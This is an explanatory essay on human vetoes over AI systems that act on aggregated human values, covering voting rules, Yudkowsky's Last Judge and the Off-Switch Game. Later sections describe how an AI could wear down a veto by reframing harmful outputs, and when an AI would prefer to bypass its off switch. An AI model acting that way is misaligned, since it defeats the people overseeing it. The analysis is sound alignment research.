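# Who should hold a final veto over an AI acting on aggregated human values

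## What would it mean to veto a value-aggregating AI?

A value-aggregating AI chooses what to do by combining the values or preferences of many people under a fixed rule. In a very ambitious version of the idea, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a machine much more intelligent than any human should act on the combined wishes of humankind. Companies that train chatbots already use a more ordinary version, merging the judgments of many human raters into one score and training the model to score well. The system's output is whatever it proposes after combining people's values, whether a single decision, a general rule or a whole plan. A veto is the power to stop an output from taking effect, but not to replace it with another.

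Presidents in many countries can veto new laws, but it is harder to say whether one person or a small body should have a similar power over an AI that acts for millions. A veto would let its holder override everybody else's judgment when the AI is working as intended, though it may also be the last chance to catch a mistake when the AI isn't.

### Many rankings, one output

Social choice theory studies this kind of combining. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or judgments, into collective outputs. A small invented example shows why this involves more than arithmetic.

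A town of 100 people lies on a river that sometimes floods, and the town has put an AI in charge of its flood policy. The AI can build a dam upstream, build a levee along the bank, or move the town uphill. Forty-five of the residents own land that the dam's reservoir would flood.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | dam | levee | move |
| 45 | levee | move | dam |

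Under majority rule the dam wins, since 55 people put it first. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. Under this method the levee wins with 55 + 90 = 145 points, against 110 for the dam and 45 for moving. Both results are defensible, because a majority puts the dam first, but 45 people put it last and nobody puts the levee last.

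Borda's contemporary Condorcet favoured the option that wins every head-to-head contest, which here is the dam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, philosophers and voting theorists still have not settled the argument between Borda and Condorcet. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* gives an example with 55 voters in which five counting methods produce five different winners.

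AI developers already take sides in this dispute, often without meaning to. To train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually have raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that this method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each answer any score. Some developers first replace each split among the raters with the majority's verdict. This looks like data cleaning, but it changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The town's AI would build the levee with standard training and the dam with this extra step.

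The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the AI adds a fourth, the same dam a little further upstream, which every resident likes slightly less than the original site. With four options, the points run from three down to zero, and the dam now beats the levee by 210 to 190, even though no resident has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues see this as a natural risk for language models, which produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that are close to each other, but then someone has to decide when two answers count as close.

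### The choices that come before the counting

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) divides the designer's work into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify those values) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum argues that the designer cannot "let the AI figure it out", because these choices determine how the AI would figure anything out. People who already have standing can decide who else gets it, as men in the United States did when they first voted to give women the vote.

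The choice of who has standing can decide the result. If eleven farmers downstream who would lose their water to the dam also get a vote, the dam loses even under majority rule, by 56 to 55. Children are a larger group, since about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and future generations are a much larger one. Baum also considers animals, as well as AIs, which could outvote everyone else by copying themselves.

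The way researchers measure people's values can change what an AI does. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which the yearly rates ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means people value a later benefit more than an immediate one, and an infinite rate means they give the later benefit no value. Much of the spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured the rates. An AI planning flood defenses would build for the next century if it used the lowest rates and build nothing if it used the highest.

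Asking people what they want and watching what they choose can also give different answers. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI that saw only the past choices predicted 74% of each person's new choices, on average, against 71% for an AI that saw only the instructions. For about a quarter of the subjects, the instructions worked better. The subjects picked the better of their two AIs no more reliably than chance, which is a problem for anyone who would let people choose the method used for them. Better measurement would not remove the worry raised in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that people partly form their preferences while dealing with the AI, so the system helps produce the preferences it measures.

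The river town is an easy case for aggregation because one option wins every head-to-head contest. Baum recalls Condorcet's example of three people whose rankings form a cycle, so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. In such a case, the designer has to break the cycle somewhere. Weighing how strongly people feel would help, but only if there is some way to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

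If Baum is right, the designers of a value-aggregating AI have already used a good deal of discretion before there is a decision to veto, so the veto-holder is not overriding a neutral count of people's values. That weakens the objection that a veto interferes with the people's decision, but it doesn't show that adding one more person's discretion would improve the result.

### What people say and what they would want

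The table records what the townspeople say they want. Suppose that six of the 55 put the dam first only because they believe a levee would fail within ten years, and that they are wrong. If they had known this, they would have put the levee first. The count would then be 49 for the dam and 51 for the levee, so the levee now wins under both counting rules.

Stated preferences are the ones people express, while extrapolated preferences are the ones they would have if they were better informed or had thought longer. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you infer that your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

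Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, wherever those wishes agree. *Positive Alignment* (2026), however, does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. Baum doubts that the extrapolated wishes would always be better than people's current ones, and points to the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children.

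A veto-holder can check a vote by recounting it, but has no equivalent check when an AI extrapolates what people would have thought. Suppose a town votes 55 to 45 for a dam over a levee, and the AI proposes the levee because it predicts that six of the dam's supporters would have come to prefer it. The veto-holder then has to judge whether that prediction is right or the AI has misunderstood the voters.

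A deliberative poll approximates people's informed preferences. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). Average opinions often shift considerably. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), Jang, Min and colleagues tested whether language models could reproduce one such poll, held in South Korea in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' records and ran them on six models. The simulated citizens' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, but after they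 debated, a majority favoured halting construction in all six.

Jang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and gave each simulated citizen only five facts about the person it stood for, so a stronger system with richer data might extrapolate much better. But when they reran the exercise without letting the simulated citizens see what the others wrote, the results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates. A lively, reasonable-looking transcript is therefore poor evidence that the extrapolation behind it is right, and a veto-holder would probably get to read such a transcript.

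### Five questions about any veto

International IDEA's *Presidential Veto Powers* (2014), a guide for constitution drafters, defines a presidential veto as a rule that lets the president refuse assent to a bill and so stop it from becoming law. Countries differ in the grounds they permit for a veto and in how hard it is to overturn. A veto over an AI needs a more detailed definition, because an AI's output may be less familiar than a bill.

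| Question | Some possible answers |
|---|---|
| What can the veto-holder block? | one decision; the aggregation rule; the launch of the whole system |
| When? | before the output takes effect; within a fixed period; at any time while someone can still reverse it |
| For how long? | for good; for a set time; until the AI proposes the same thing again |
| What is the default? | things stay as they are; the AI tries a fallback; the AI shuts down |
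| Who can overturn the veto? | nobody; a large majority of some assembly; a court |

A veto is absolute if nobody can overturn it, and suspensive if it only delays a proposal and lapses when the same proposal is adopted again under set conditions. Writers on AI also use "override" to mean a human overruling the machine, but here it means another body overturning a veto.

A veto's effect depends on whether it covers single decisions, the aggregation rule or the AI's launch. When a duplicate dam site tips a Borda count, someone who can block only single decisions sees the result, "dam", but can't tell that a redundant entry on the list produced it. A veto over the aggregation rule would let the holder block the faulty rule, but they would have to use it before knowing what results the rule will give. With a veto over the launch, a single approval covers everything the AI does afterwards, including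 outputs that nobody has imagined yet.

### When blocking turns into choosing

Constitutions often give someone who can block a decision some power to choose the outcome as well. According to *Origins of Presidential Conditional Agenda-Setting Power in Latin America*, ten Latin American constitutions allow the president to send a bill back with additions, deletions or substitutions. This is more than a veto as defined here, because it gives presidents "positive power to alter the choices faced by Congress", which refusing the whole bill does not.

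A power to refuse can also become a power to choose if the holder may use it repeatedly. Suppose that after each block the town's AI removes the blocked option and counts again. Under the Borda count, the levee comes up first. If the holder blocks it, the dam beats moving by 55 to 45, and if the holder blocks the dam too, the town moves. Under majority rule, the order is dam, levee, move. A holder with one block can therefore get either the dam or the levee, whichever of the two rules the designers picked. A holder with two blocks can get any of the three options, including moving the town, even though all 100 residents would rather have the levee. In general, a holder with *k* blocks who knows the order of the outputs in advance can choose any of the first *k* + 1.

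Vetoing is still not the same as choosing outright. The holder cannot add an option that the AI never offers, and a holder who sees one output at a time must reject it without knowing whether the next will be better. An AI that never runs out of options might also respond to a veto of a dam by proposing the same dam fifty metres upstream, and keep doing so until the holder gives up. Somebody would have to decide what counts as the same output.

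Arbital describes a scheme meant to stop people from using a veto to get an outcome they prefer. The AI extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to building it. These simulated voters then accept or reject the output extrapolated from everyone's wishes, but cannot correct it. If they reject it, they vote on a fallback, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down. The scheme removes any thought that they might prefer the fallback, so they judge only whether the output is too horrible to allow. Designers can do this because the voters are simulated. With a living veto-holder, they are left with cruder tools, such as a cap on the number of vetoes or a list of permitted grounds.

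### What happens after a no

Someone who can veto only once chooses between the AI's output and the default, meaning what happens if the output is vetoed. Whoever sets the default therefore decides one of the two options.

The natural default after a veto is that nothing changes, which does the town little harm in a dry decade. If the holder blocks the levee in the spring and the AI returns with a better plan in the autumn, the delay may well be worth it. But if the river is already rising, doing nothing is worse than all three options, and people drown whichever option they wanted. If the holder lives on the hill, where the flood can't reach them, they can also block plans more freely than the others would like.

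Shutting down an AI that has run a town's pumps for ten years changes a great deal, and quickly, unless someone has kept the old controls working and still knows how to use them. Yudkowsky wanted an early version of his system to leave a problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way whenever human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate. He also wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Both rules assume that stopping is the safer mistake, which is reasonable for an AI about to remake the world but wrong for one holding back a flood. A veto with one fixed default would treat both cases the same way.

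## What was the "Last Judge" meant to do?

Yudkowsky's Last Judge is a person who looks at the future an AI would bring about, before anyone starts the AI, and answers only yes or no. He had in mind an AI that nobody could recall once it had started, and the case for treating a shutdown as the safe default is strongest for that kind. He discusses the Last Judge in a few paragraphs of his 2004 paper and spends a good part of them arguing against it.

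### What the judge would look at

Bringing a friend lemonade because there is no orange juice is a small extrapolation, and CEV goes much further. In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI would model the mind of everyone alive and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI would not count the killing among Fred's wishes. Since people change one another's minds, the AI would also have to model their interactions. Otherwise it would extrapolate the person each of them would become alone in a padded cell.

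How much the AI should trust the result depends on three rough quantities called spread, muddle and distance. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today, who might accept it or might find it incomprehensible. When the AI looks for agreement, it considers how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

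CEV was also meant to be only a starting point. One of the AI's first questions would be what procedure humanity would want instead, and the answer could be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. A mistake in the starting procedure could therefore shape whatever replaces it, which is a good reason to check it before launch. The later account on Arbital treats CEV as too difficult for a first attempt and recommends beginning with a more limited AI built for particular tasks.

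### One bit, before the launch

Yudkowsky discussed the Last Judge as a possible safeguard in case the procedure worked as designed but still harmed people. As a precaution, the programmers could look at the predicted outcome first, but if they could also make adjustments, they could keep making them until they got the future they wanted. He regarded that as taking over the world, so he allowed them to stop the AI but not to change its course: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could shut the AI down, vote on it as a team, or leave the decision to a Last Judge, "someone chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", who would return a 1 or a 0.

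The AI system as a whole can't launch unless the Last Judge approves it. The paper gives nobody the power to overturn a veto. After approval, the programmers set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and keep no special role in what follows.

A single answer gives the judge one bit of influence over the future, because it picks between two outcomes. If the judge says no, the programmers can come back with a different way of extrapolating people. Yudkowsky would allow them "at least three tries", which he put at 1.6 bits of influence, since choosing among three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. (If the judge may also refuse all three, there are four possible outcomes, which makes two bits.) Trying sixteen versions to find a good one would take four bits, and he would call programmers who did that incompetent even if they saved the species. Arbital also favors keeping the number low, because if a project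 needs a dozen attempts, the one that finally passes is probably just the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden.

Arbital also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the programmers learn nothing from a refusal except that the judge refused. To guarantee this, the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if they enter a 0. This would stop the judge from telling friends what to change in the next version, but the judge would have to die to stop the AI, and a frightened volunteer could easily talk themselves into approving it.

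### America in 1800

Yudkowsky's main doubt was whether the past should "have a veto over the future." He imagined Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but other white Americans would see a federal government forcing one moral opinion on every state. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A future shaped by superhuman AI would probably be stranger to us than 2000 would have been to them. It might have abandoned private property, or moved everybody into computers whether they liked it or not. He was certain that something in that future would horrify us, however good it was.

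If he is right, the judge's horror is weak evidence, because good and bad futures both produce it. He tested the point by imagining that the programmers belonged to al-Qaeda, whose values he rejected. He would want them to put a lot of safeguards around any judge and to keep expecting an Islamic future, so that they weren't tempted to meddle. His rule was to follow the advice he would give them. Arbital illustrates the risk of that advice with ancient Greeks who build the same AI. They may reject a good future because it has no glorious deaths in battle if they look at the result, but if they virtuously refuse to look, they may miss a programming mistake that turns their world into paperclips.

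The comparison with 1800 assumes that the judge is a free white citizen. Somebody enslaved in Virginia in 1800 would have had an excellent reason to say yes, so the example is at least as strong an argument against choosing the judge badly as against having a judge. A complete preview would also have included two world wars and the atomic bomb, and horror at those would not have been mere prejudice. But a judge who can only say yes or no to the whole outcome can't accept abolition and refuse the bomb, since that would be steering.

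Letting a judge look at the AI's answer also creates a political problem. As Arbital points out, people who disagree about what is right can more easily accept a common method if the AI has not yet produced an answer, or does not reveal it. Once a judge has seen who wins and who loses, everyone else has a reason to find out and to put pressure on the judge.

### The infants and their parents

Tolerance doesn't settle every case, and Yudkowsky's hardest one concerns infants. If an AI gave each person only what an extrapolation of their own mind would want, it might find nothing in a six-month-old's mind that wants to become an adult human, because the push to grow up comes from the infant's genes and the expectation from its parents. The AI might then turn infants into powerful minds that never grow up in any sense their parents would recognise. This was one of his reasons for basing CEV on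 humanity's combined wishes. Allowing that outcome seemed to him like following a philosophical argument to a disastrous conclusion, but he admitted that a much later civilisation might see nothing wrong with it, and that humanity's combined wishes might favour it too.

He then asked who would want to be the judge in such a case, with "weeping and bereft parents" on one side and learned philosophical arguments for the change on the other. He did not expect this to happen, but he noted that his confidence was exactly proportional to how much he disliked the idea. He said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

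The parents' grief is a reason to stop, and the philosophy is a reason to go on. But the philosophy's author argues far better than the judge does, so it would probably sound convincing even if it were wrong. A judge who trusts the arguments will approve anything a clever enough AI proposes, while one who ignores them cannot correct the prejudices of their own century.

Yudkowsky left open whether the AI needs a Last Judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Before launch, he wanted the programmers to test whether the AI was significantly better than they were at checking that such an AI works sensibly. He tentatively thought that a finished theory would settle whether this test had to include a Last Judge. A judge seems to add little if the test is reliable, because an AI that passes is the better checker, so a human veto is probably a mistake,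 and the programmers shouldn't launch an AI that fails, whatever the judge says. A judge is useful mainly when the test may be wrong, but nobody can rule that out for a test that doesn't exist yet.

Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky relied on the judge more heavily. One questioner worried that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky had called this a real possibility, but he would not write a bill of rights into the starting procedure to prevent it, because if he drafted ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He replied that the most anyone could do was appoint a Last Judge with an off switch. The judge would then serve the purpose of a constitution's list of rights, but people could not read the judge's decisions in advance as they can read a list.

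### The brakes inside the AI

CEV has safeguards of its own. One is that it sets a lower bar for preventing things than for bringing them about, and both bars depend on how specific the wish is. It needs little agreement to rule out one narrow danger but a great deal to steer humanity towards one particular future. Yudkowsky gives the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. The AI also gives less weight to instructions the further ahead it looks, while the weight it gives to warnings falls much more slowly.

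The extrapolated people can also reject the whole scheme. If they would not want an AI that acts on their extrapolated wishes, the AI replaces itself with something they do want or shuts down in an orderly way. The AI would also try to predict what people will regret, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

Within two days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about making it so easy to block things, and he left those doubts in the paper. He worried that such rules might make the system too hard to change. If the programmers' first version had a flaw that most of humanity would fix, a smaller group could keep it in place. A rule requiring compromise is especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise over whether to remove it. He now wanted a strong enough victory to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. The blocking rule could stay in the starting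 version only if it did not require "unrealistic unanimity" or otherwise prevent better rules from being adopted.

A Last Judge creates less of this inertia because the judge acts only before the launch, whereas a rule inside the AI keeps favouring whoever wants things to stay as they are.

### Do the brakes make a judge redundant?

Both brakes depend on consulting extrapolated people, so they fail if the extrapolation fails. Yudkowsky joked that one could call a process "volition-extrapolation" even if it models Fred as a potted plant and decodes the waving of his leaves. Such a process would be unlikely to show that Fred wants a shutdown. In the river town, an AI that wrongly predicts that everyone would come to favour moving uphill will also predict that nobody would object, so neither brake will engage.

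A Last Judge is a mind that the AI did not construct, so it might notice that the people on the hill are miserable. But the judge sees only a forecast, which depends on a model of those same people. If the AI has misunderstood what they would want, it may well have misunderstood how they would feel, and would then show the judge contented families. The judge therefore adds protection when the AI correctly predicts what will happen but is wrong about whether people would want it. If the AI is wrong about both, the judge fails along with the brakes.

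A judge could also catch mistakes in how the AI combines people's wishes. For example, in one version of CEV, a delegate for each person bargains with all the others, and if they can't agree, a lottery decides whose wishes the AI carries out. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a LessWrong post, explains that the more harm a group wants to do to everybody else, the more the others will concede to keep it from winning the lottery.

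Arbital gives an example in which 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven counts as +1 and getting nothing as 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, slightly worse than nothing. So they do better to hand over the entire future in return for safety. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and credited it to Thomas Cederborg. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

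This problem arises even when every delegate represents its person perfectly, so more accurate extrapolation would not have helped. A human judge who saw a world that belonged to 1% of its people would probably have vetoed it.

Majority rule has a similar weakness. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that if an AI always picks the option that wins every head-to-head contest, a united 51% could have it hurt the other 49% as much as possible, even if they cared very little about doing so. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter them, but a powerful enough AI removes that risk. A judge could easily recognise this outcome as wrong, unless the judge belonged to the 51%.

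### When the check fails

Another LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, accepts that such a check might help but argues against relying on it. The off switch may fail to trigger because someone built it wrongly. If the team launched only because it trusted the switch, the switch helped cause the disaster. Reckless people who are sure they have given the AI the right goal may remove the check. After several vetoes, sensible people may also reasonably conclude that the check is broken and remove it, particularly if a rival is about to launch something worse.

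Hibbard (2005) had raised the problem of rivals long before. *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* asked how one AI's decision to shut down would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by other methods. Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which published Yudkowsky's paper, was unlikely to build one before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. He also objected that Yudkowsky's advice to stay out of political arguments over AI design left the institute with no way to influence these rivals. Yudkowsky had written that a veto before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before". This holds only if nobody else launches in the meantime, and every veto gives rivals more time to do so.

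A check can also create false confidence. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that a driver who thinks a seatbelt protects against everything would be safer without one, though a sane driver is better off wearing it. The post's more worrying comparison is with brakes, which can prevent a crash and so let a driver reach a place where something worse happens. Similarly, a judge who catches every programming error lets the team keep trying until it builds exactly the AI it intended. If the intended goal was terrible, only the errors were preventing the team from achieving it. This requires a judge who recognises malfunctions but not bad goals. Such a judge is quite likely, because anyone can see that a world of paperclips is wrong, while a judge who shares the team's values will tend to like its goal.

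These objections all apply to an ordinary human judge, some more strongly. The programmers can replace a person without any engineering. A human may also misread the forecast, take a bribe or lose their nerve.

### Whose mind holds the switch?

Yudkowsky's Last Judge was a living person, but *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* is mostly about giving the veto to an extrapolated one. Arbital proposes a check of this kind, a vote by the AI's extrapolated contributors. The appeal is that a judge who knew more and had thought longer might not react like America in 1800. The post objects that there are very many ways to turn a person into another, supposedly wiser mind, and that none of them is objectively correct. The veto therefore belongs to "whatever mind" the chosen procedure happens to produce.

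Suppose the designers extrapolate a man called Steve, but rely on a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is. The result is highly intelligent and derived from Steve's neurons, but it is not a version of Steve. It understands what has happened, and because it knows it did not come from a human, it feels deeply uncomfortable about blocking anything humans have started. It therefore lets through an AI it dislikes. Steve wouldn't share that scruple, but he doesn't understand what is wrong with the AI; if he did, he would not have joined the project. The AI won't step in either, because the faulty definitions are part of what defines its goal.

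The designers might try to guard against this by requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it. But this requirement would favour a mind called Dave who approves of a procedure only if it produces Dave, and exclude any version of Steve who objects to procedures that favour minds like Dave. It can also exclude the most useful judges. If the AI's goal and its judge both come from extrapolation, they may share a hidden error, and a judge who noticed it would disapprove of the procedure and be excluded.

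These are thought experiments, and a judge who feels uneasy about not being human is just one of many possibilities. The worry about hidden errors is more general and also applies to CEV's internal brakes. An extrapolated judge is least reliable when the extrapolation has gone wrong, which is also when a veto is most needed.

An ordinary human judge avoids much of this, because everyone can know who holds the switch and can question that person beforehand. But the human still depends on the AI's forecast and probably shares some assumptions with the people who appointed them, and the argument from 1800 applies to them in full. The human seems the better choice for a malfunction that anyone would recognise, but neither judge looks reliable for a strange future that might be either moral progress or a disaster.

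Hibbard wanted the AI to interact with humanity continuously and learn from people's happiness and unhappiness, instead of working out a "final" set of wishes in advance. He also doubted that the wishes would converge, since any prediction covers a range of possible futures. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a real superintelligence could tell people from drawings, but that ability would not by itself make the AI care about the difference. His complaint about finality is a little unfair to CEV, which could rewrite itself, but it is a good objection to the Last Judge, who sees one forecast and answers once. If people later discovered that the judge had approved something dreadful, they could appeal only to the AI.

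## When does a human veto prevent more harm than it causes?

The Last Judge could stop a disaster or throw away a good future, and anyone with a veto over an AI could do the same on a smaller scale. Whether a veto prevents more harm than it causes depends on how often the AI goes wrong, how reliably the veto-holder notices, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. This condition can be written in one line of algebra, but it is much harder to estimate the numbers reliably. Studies of how well people check algorithms have mostly found that they do it poorly.

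### The price of a wrong no

Suppose an AI's output is disastrous with probability *p* and good otherwise. The holder blocks disastrous outputs at rate *h* and good ones at rate *f*. A disastrous output that gets through is a miss, and a good output that the holder blocks is a false alarm. Each disaster the holder stops avoids a harm *L*, while each false alarm loses a benefit *B*. The veto pays when

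*p* · *h* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

The left side is the average harm that the veto prevents per output, and the right side is the average benefit that it destroys.

Suppose one in a hundred outputs from the river town's AI would be disastrous, and the veto holder blocks 80% of those but also 20% of the good ones. A good output produces 10 units of benefit. If a disaster causes 1,000 units of harm, the veto prevents an average of 8 units of harm per output and loses 1.98 units of benefit. If a disaster causes only 100, the veto prevents 0.8 units and still loses 1.98, so the town would do better without it, even though the holder is right four times out of five. With these error rates, the veto helps only if a disaster's harm is more than about 25 times the benefit of a good output.

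Both *L* and *B* depend on the default. If the town can safely wait for a better plan, *B* is small. During a flood, *B* may be many lives, and the same veto holder becomes dangerous even with the same error rates.

If the holder decides by coin flip, *h* = *f* and the condition reduces to *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*. This holds only if the AI's outputs do more harm than good on average, in which case the town should switch the AI off rather than veto at random. A cautious holder adds nothing unless they can also tell bad outputs from good ones.

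The condition compares an AI that has a veto-holder with the same AI without one, so it leaves out the option of not running the AI at all. If a disaster causes 10,000 units of harm, the veto in the example prevents 80 units of harm per output. But the holder misses a fifth of the disasters, which cause an average of 20 units of harm per output, while the good outputs that survive the veto bring only 7.92 units of benefit. The town should want the veto if the AI runs, but it should prefer to turn the AI off. Showing that a system is safe because a human can stop it requires this second comparison too.

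The algebra also leaves out the value of the holder's time. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous and a disaster does 1,000 units of harm, a holder who catches 80% of disasters prevents an average of 0.08 units of harm per output. A review that takes more than 0.08 units' worth of time isn't justified, even if the holder never raises a false alarm.

### Asking again

So far, the holder has reviewed each output only once. Now suppose the AI resubmits whatever the holder blocks, and the holder judges it afresh each time. A bad output has a 20% chance of passing at each attempt, so its chance of passing within five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Yudkowsky would have allowed three tries before a launch, which would give a bad design about a 49% chance of passing if every version were as bad as the first.

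Letting the AI ask again also helps good outputs, and much more than it helps bad ones. The holder would have to block a good output five times in a row to stop it, which happens about once in 3,000 cases. When a disaster does 100 units of harm, asking again makes the veto worthwhile, because the veto then prevents 0.33 units of harm per output and destroys almost no benefit, apart from the delays. When a disaster does 1,000 units of harm, asking again reduces the veto's net value from about 6.0 to 3.3. Letting the AI ask again is therefore sensible for ordinary decisions but a bad idea for any that could be catastrophic.

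All this assumes that the holder's judgments are independent, but real holders remember their earlier ones. Someone who found a real flaw the first time will probably find it again, which makes the 67% too pessimistic. But every refusal also gives the AI some information about what the holder objects to. An AI could succeed more than 67% of the time if it used that information to change the presentation without removing the harm, or if it persisted until the holder gave in.

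### Five judges instead of one

A committee can miss fewer bad outputs and wrongly block fewer good ones than a single judge. The table is for five judges who decide independently, each catching 70% of bad outputs and wrongly blocking 10% of good ones. Its last three columns show the harm prevented minus the benefit destroyed, per output, with *p* = 0.01 and *B* = 10 as before.

| Who can block | Bad outputs blocked | Good outputs blocked | Net gain, *L* = 100 | Net gain, *L* = 1,000 | Net gain, *L* = 10,000 |
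|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single judge | 70% | 10% | −0.3 | 6.0 | 69 |
| any one of the five | 99.8% | 41% | −3.1 | 5.9 | 96 |
| any three of the five | 84% | 0.9% | 0.8 | 8.3 | 84 |

Requiring three votes to block an output catches more disasters than a single judge does and blocks fewer good outputs. Letting any one member block catches nearly every disaster but also blocks two in five good outputs, so it becomes the better rule only when a disaster is at least about 250 times as bad as a good output is good. At the highest stakes in the table, it is the only one of the three rules that makes the AI worth running, because under the other two the harm from missed disasters outweighs the benefit of all the good outputs.

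The weak point is the assumption that the judges catch bad outputs independently. Five judges who trained together, or who all read the same forecast from the same AI, tend to miss the same things. Suppose that a fifth of bad outputs look fine to all five judges, and that each judge catches 87.5% of the rest, so that each still catches 70% overall. The committee in which any member can block now catches 80% of bad outputs instead of 99.8%, so it misses about eighty times as many. The three-vote committee catches 79% instead of 84%.

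Shared fears similarly increase the share of good outputs that are wrongly blocked. If 5% of good outputs alarm all five judges at once, and each judge still blocks 10% of good outputs overall, the three-vote committee wrongly blocks about 5% of them instead of 0.9%. If the five always agree, they act as a single judge, and the voting rule makes no difference.

This worry has some experimental support. Researchers who study visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, tried having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this did not help them find rare targets. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats correlated errors as the most dangerous kind of failure when people and AI work together, for instance when a person defers uncritically to a wrong output. It proposes measuring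 how often the person and the AI together catch a problem, instead of scoring the AI alone. The same advice would suit a committee, because five members' separate accuracy scores are a poor guide to what all five would miss.

### The same calculation, done by the AI

A veto also works only if the AI chooses not to bypass it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it isn't sure what that is, and the person knows but can't write it all down. The machine can act at once and bypass the person, propose its plan and wait for an answer, or switch itself off.

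Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes mistakes, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The veto doesn't conflict with the AI's goal of benefiting the person, because it only stops plans that would have harmed them.

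If the person gives the wrong answer at the same rate *e* for good and bad plans, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*. That falls to 2 when *e* reaches 40%, and above that rate the AI does better to bypass the person. The break-even error rate equals the AI's own chance of being wrong whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI leans towards acting. An AI that is 99% sure of its plan would therefore wait only for somebody who errs less than 1% of the time.

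This is the veto condition again, with *p* = 0.4 and *L* = *B* = 10, except that *p* is now the AI's estimate. This matters because an AI that is wrong about what people want may be very confident, and it will then assign little value to the veto when people most need it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an AI never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human's decision, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether its plan would help or harm. An AI that is certain of the human's preferences will wait only if the human is faultless. They give an unaccompanied toddler in a self-driving car as an example of a fallible human who should not have an off switch.

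They also worked out what happens in between, for an AI whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

π′ is how much more likely the person is to approve when the plan gets slightly better, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person reverses what the AI would have done. The second term is what the AI would lose if those reversals were random. The first term is what it gains because they depend on how good the plan is, and this gain grows with the AI's uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

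Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that if designers make an AI more unsure of itself than the evidence warrants, it does less good for the person it serves. The loss grows with the number of options the AI has to choose from.

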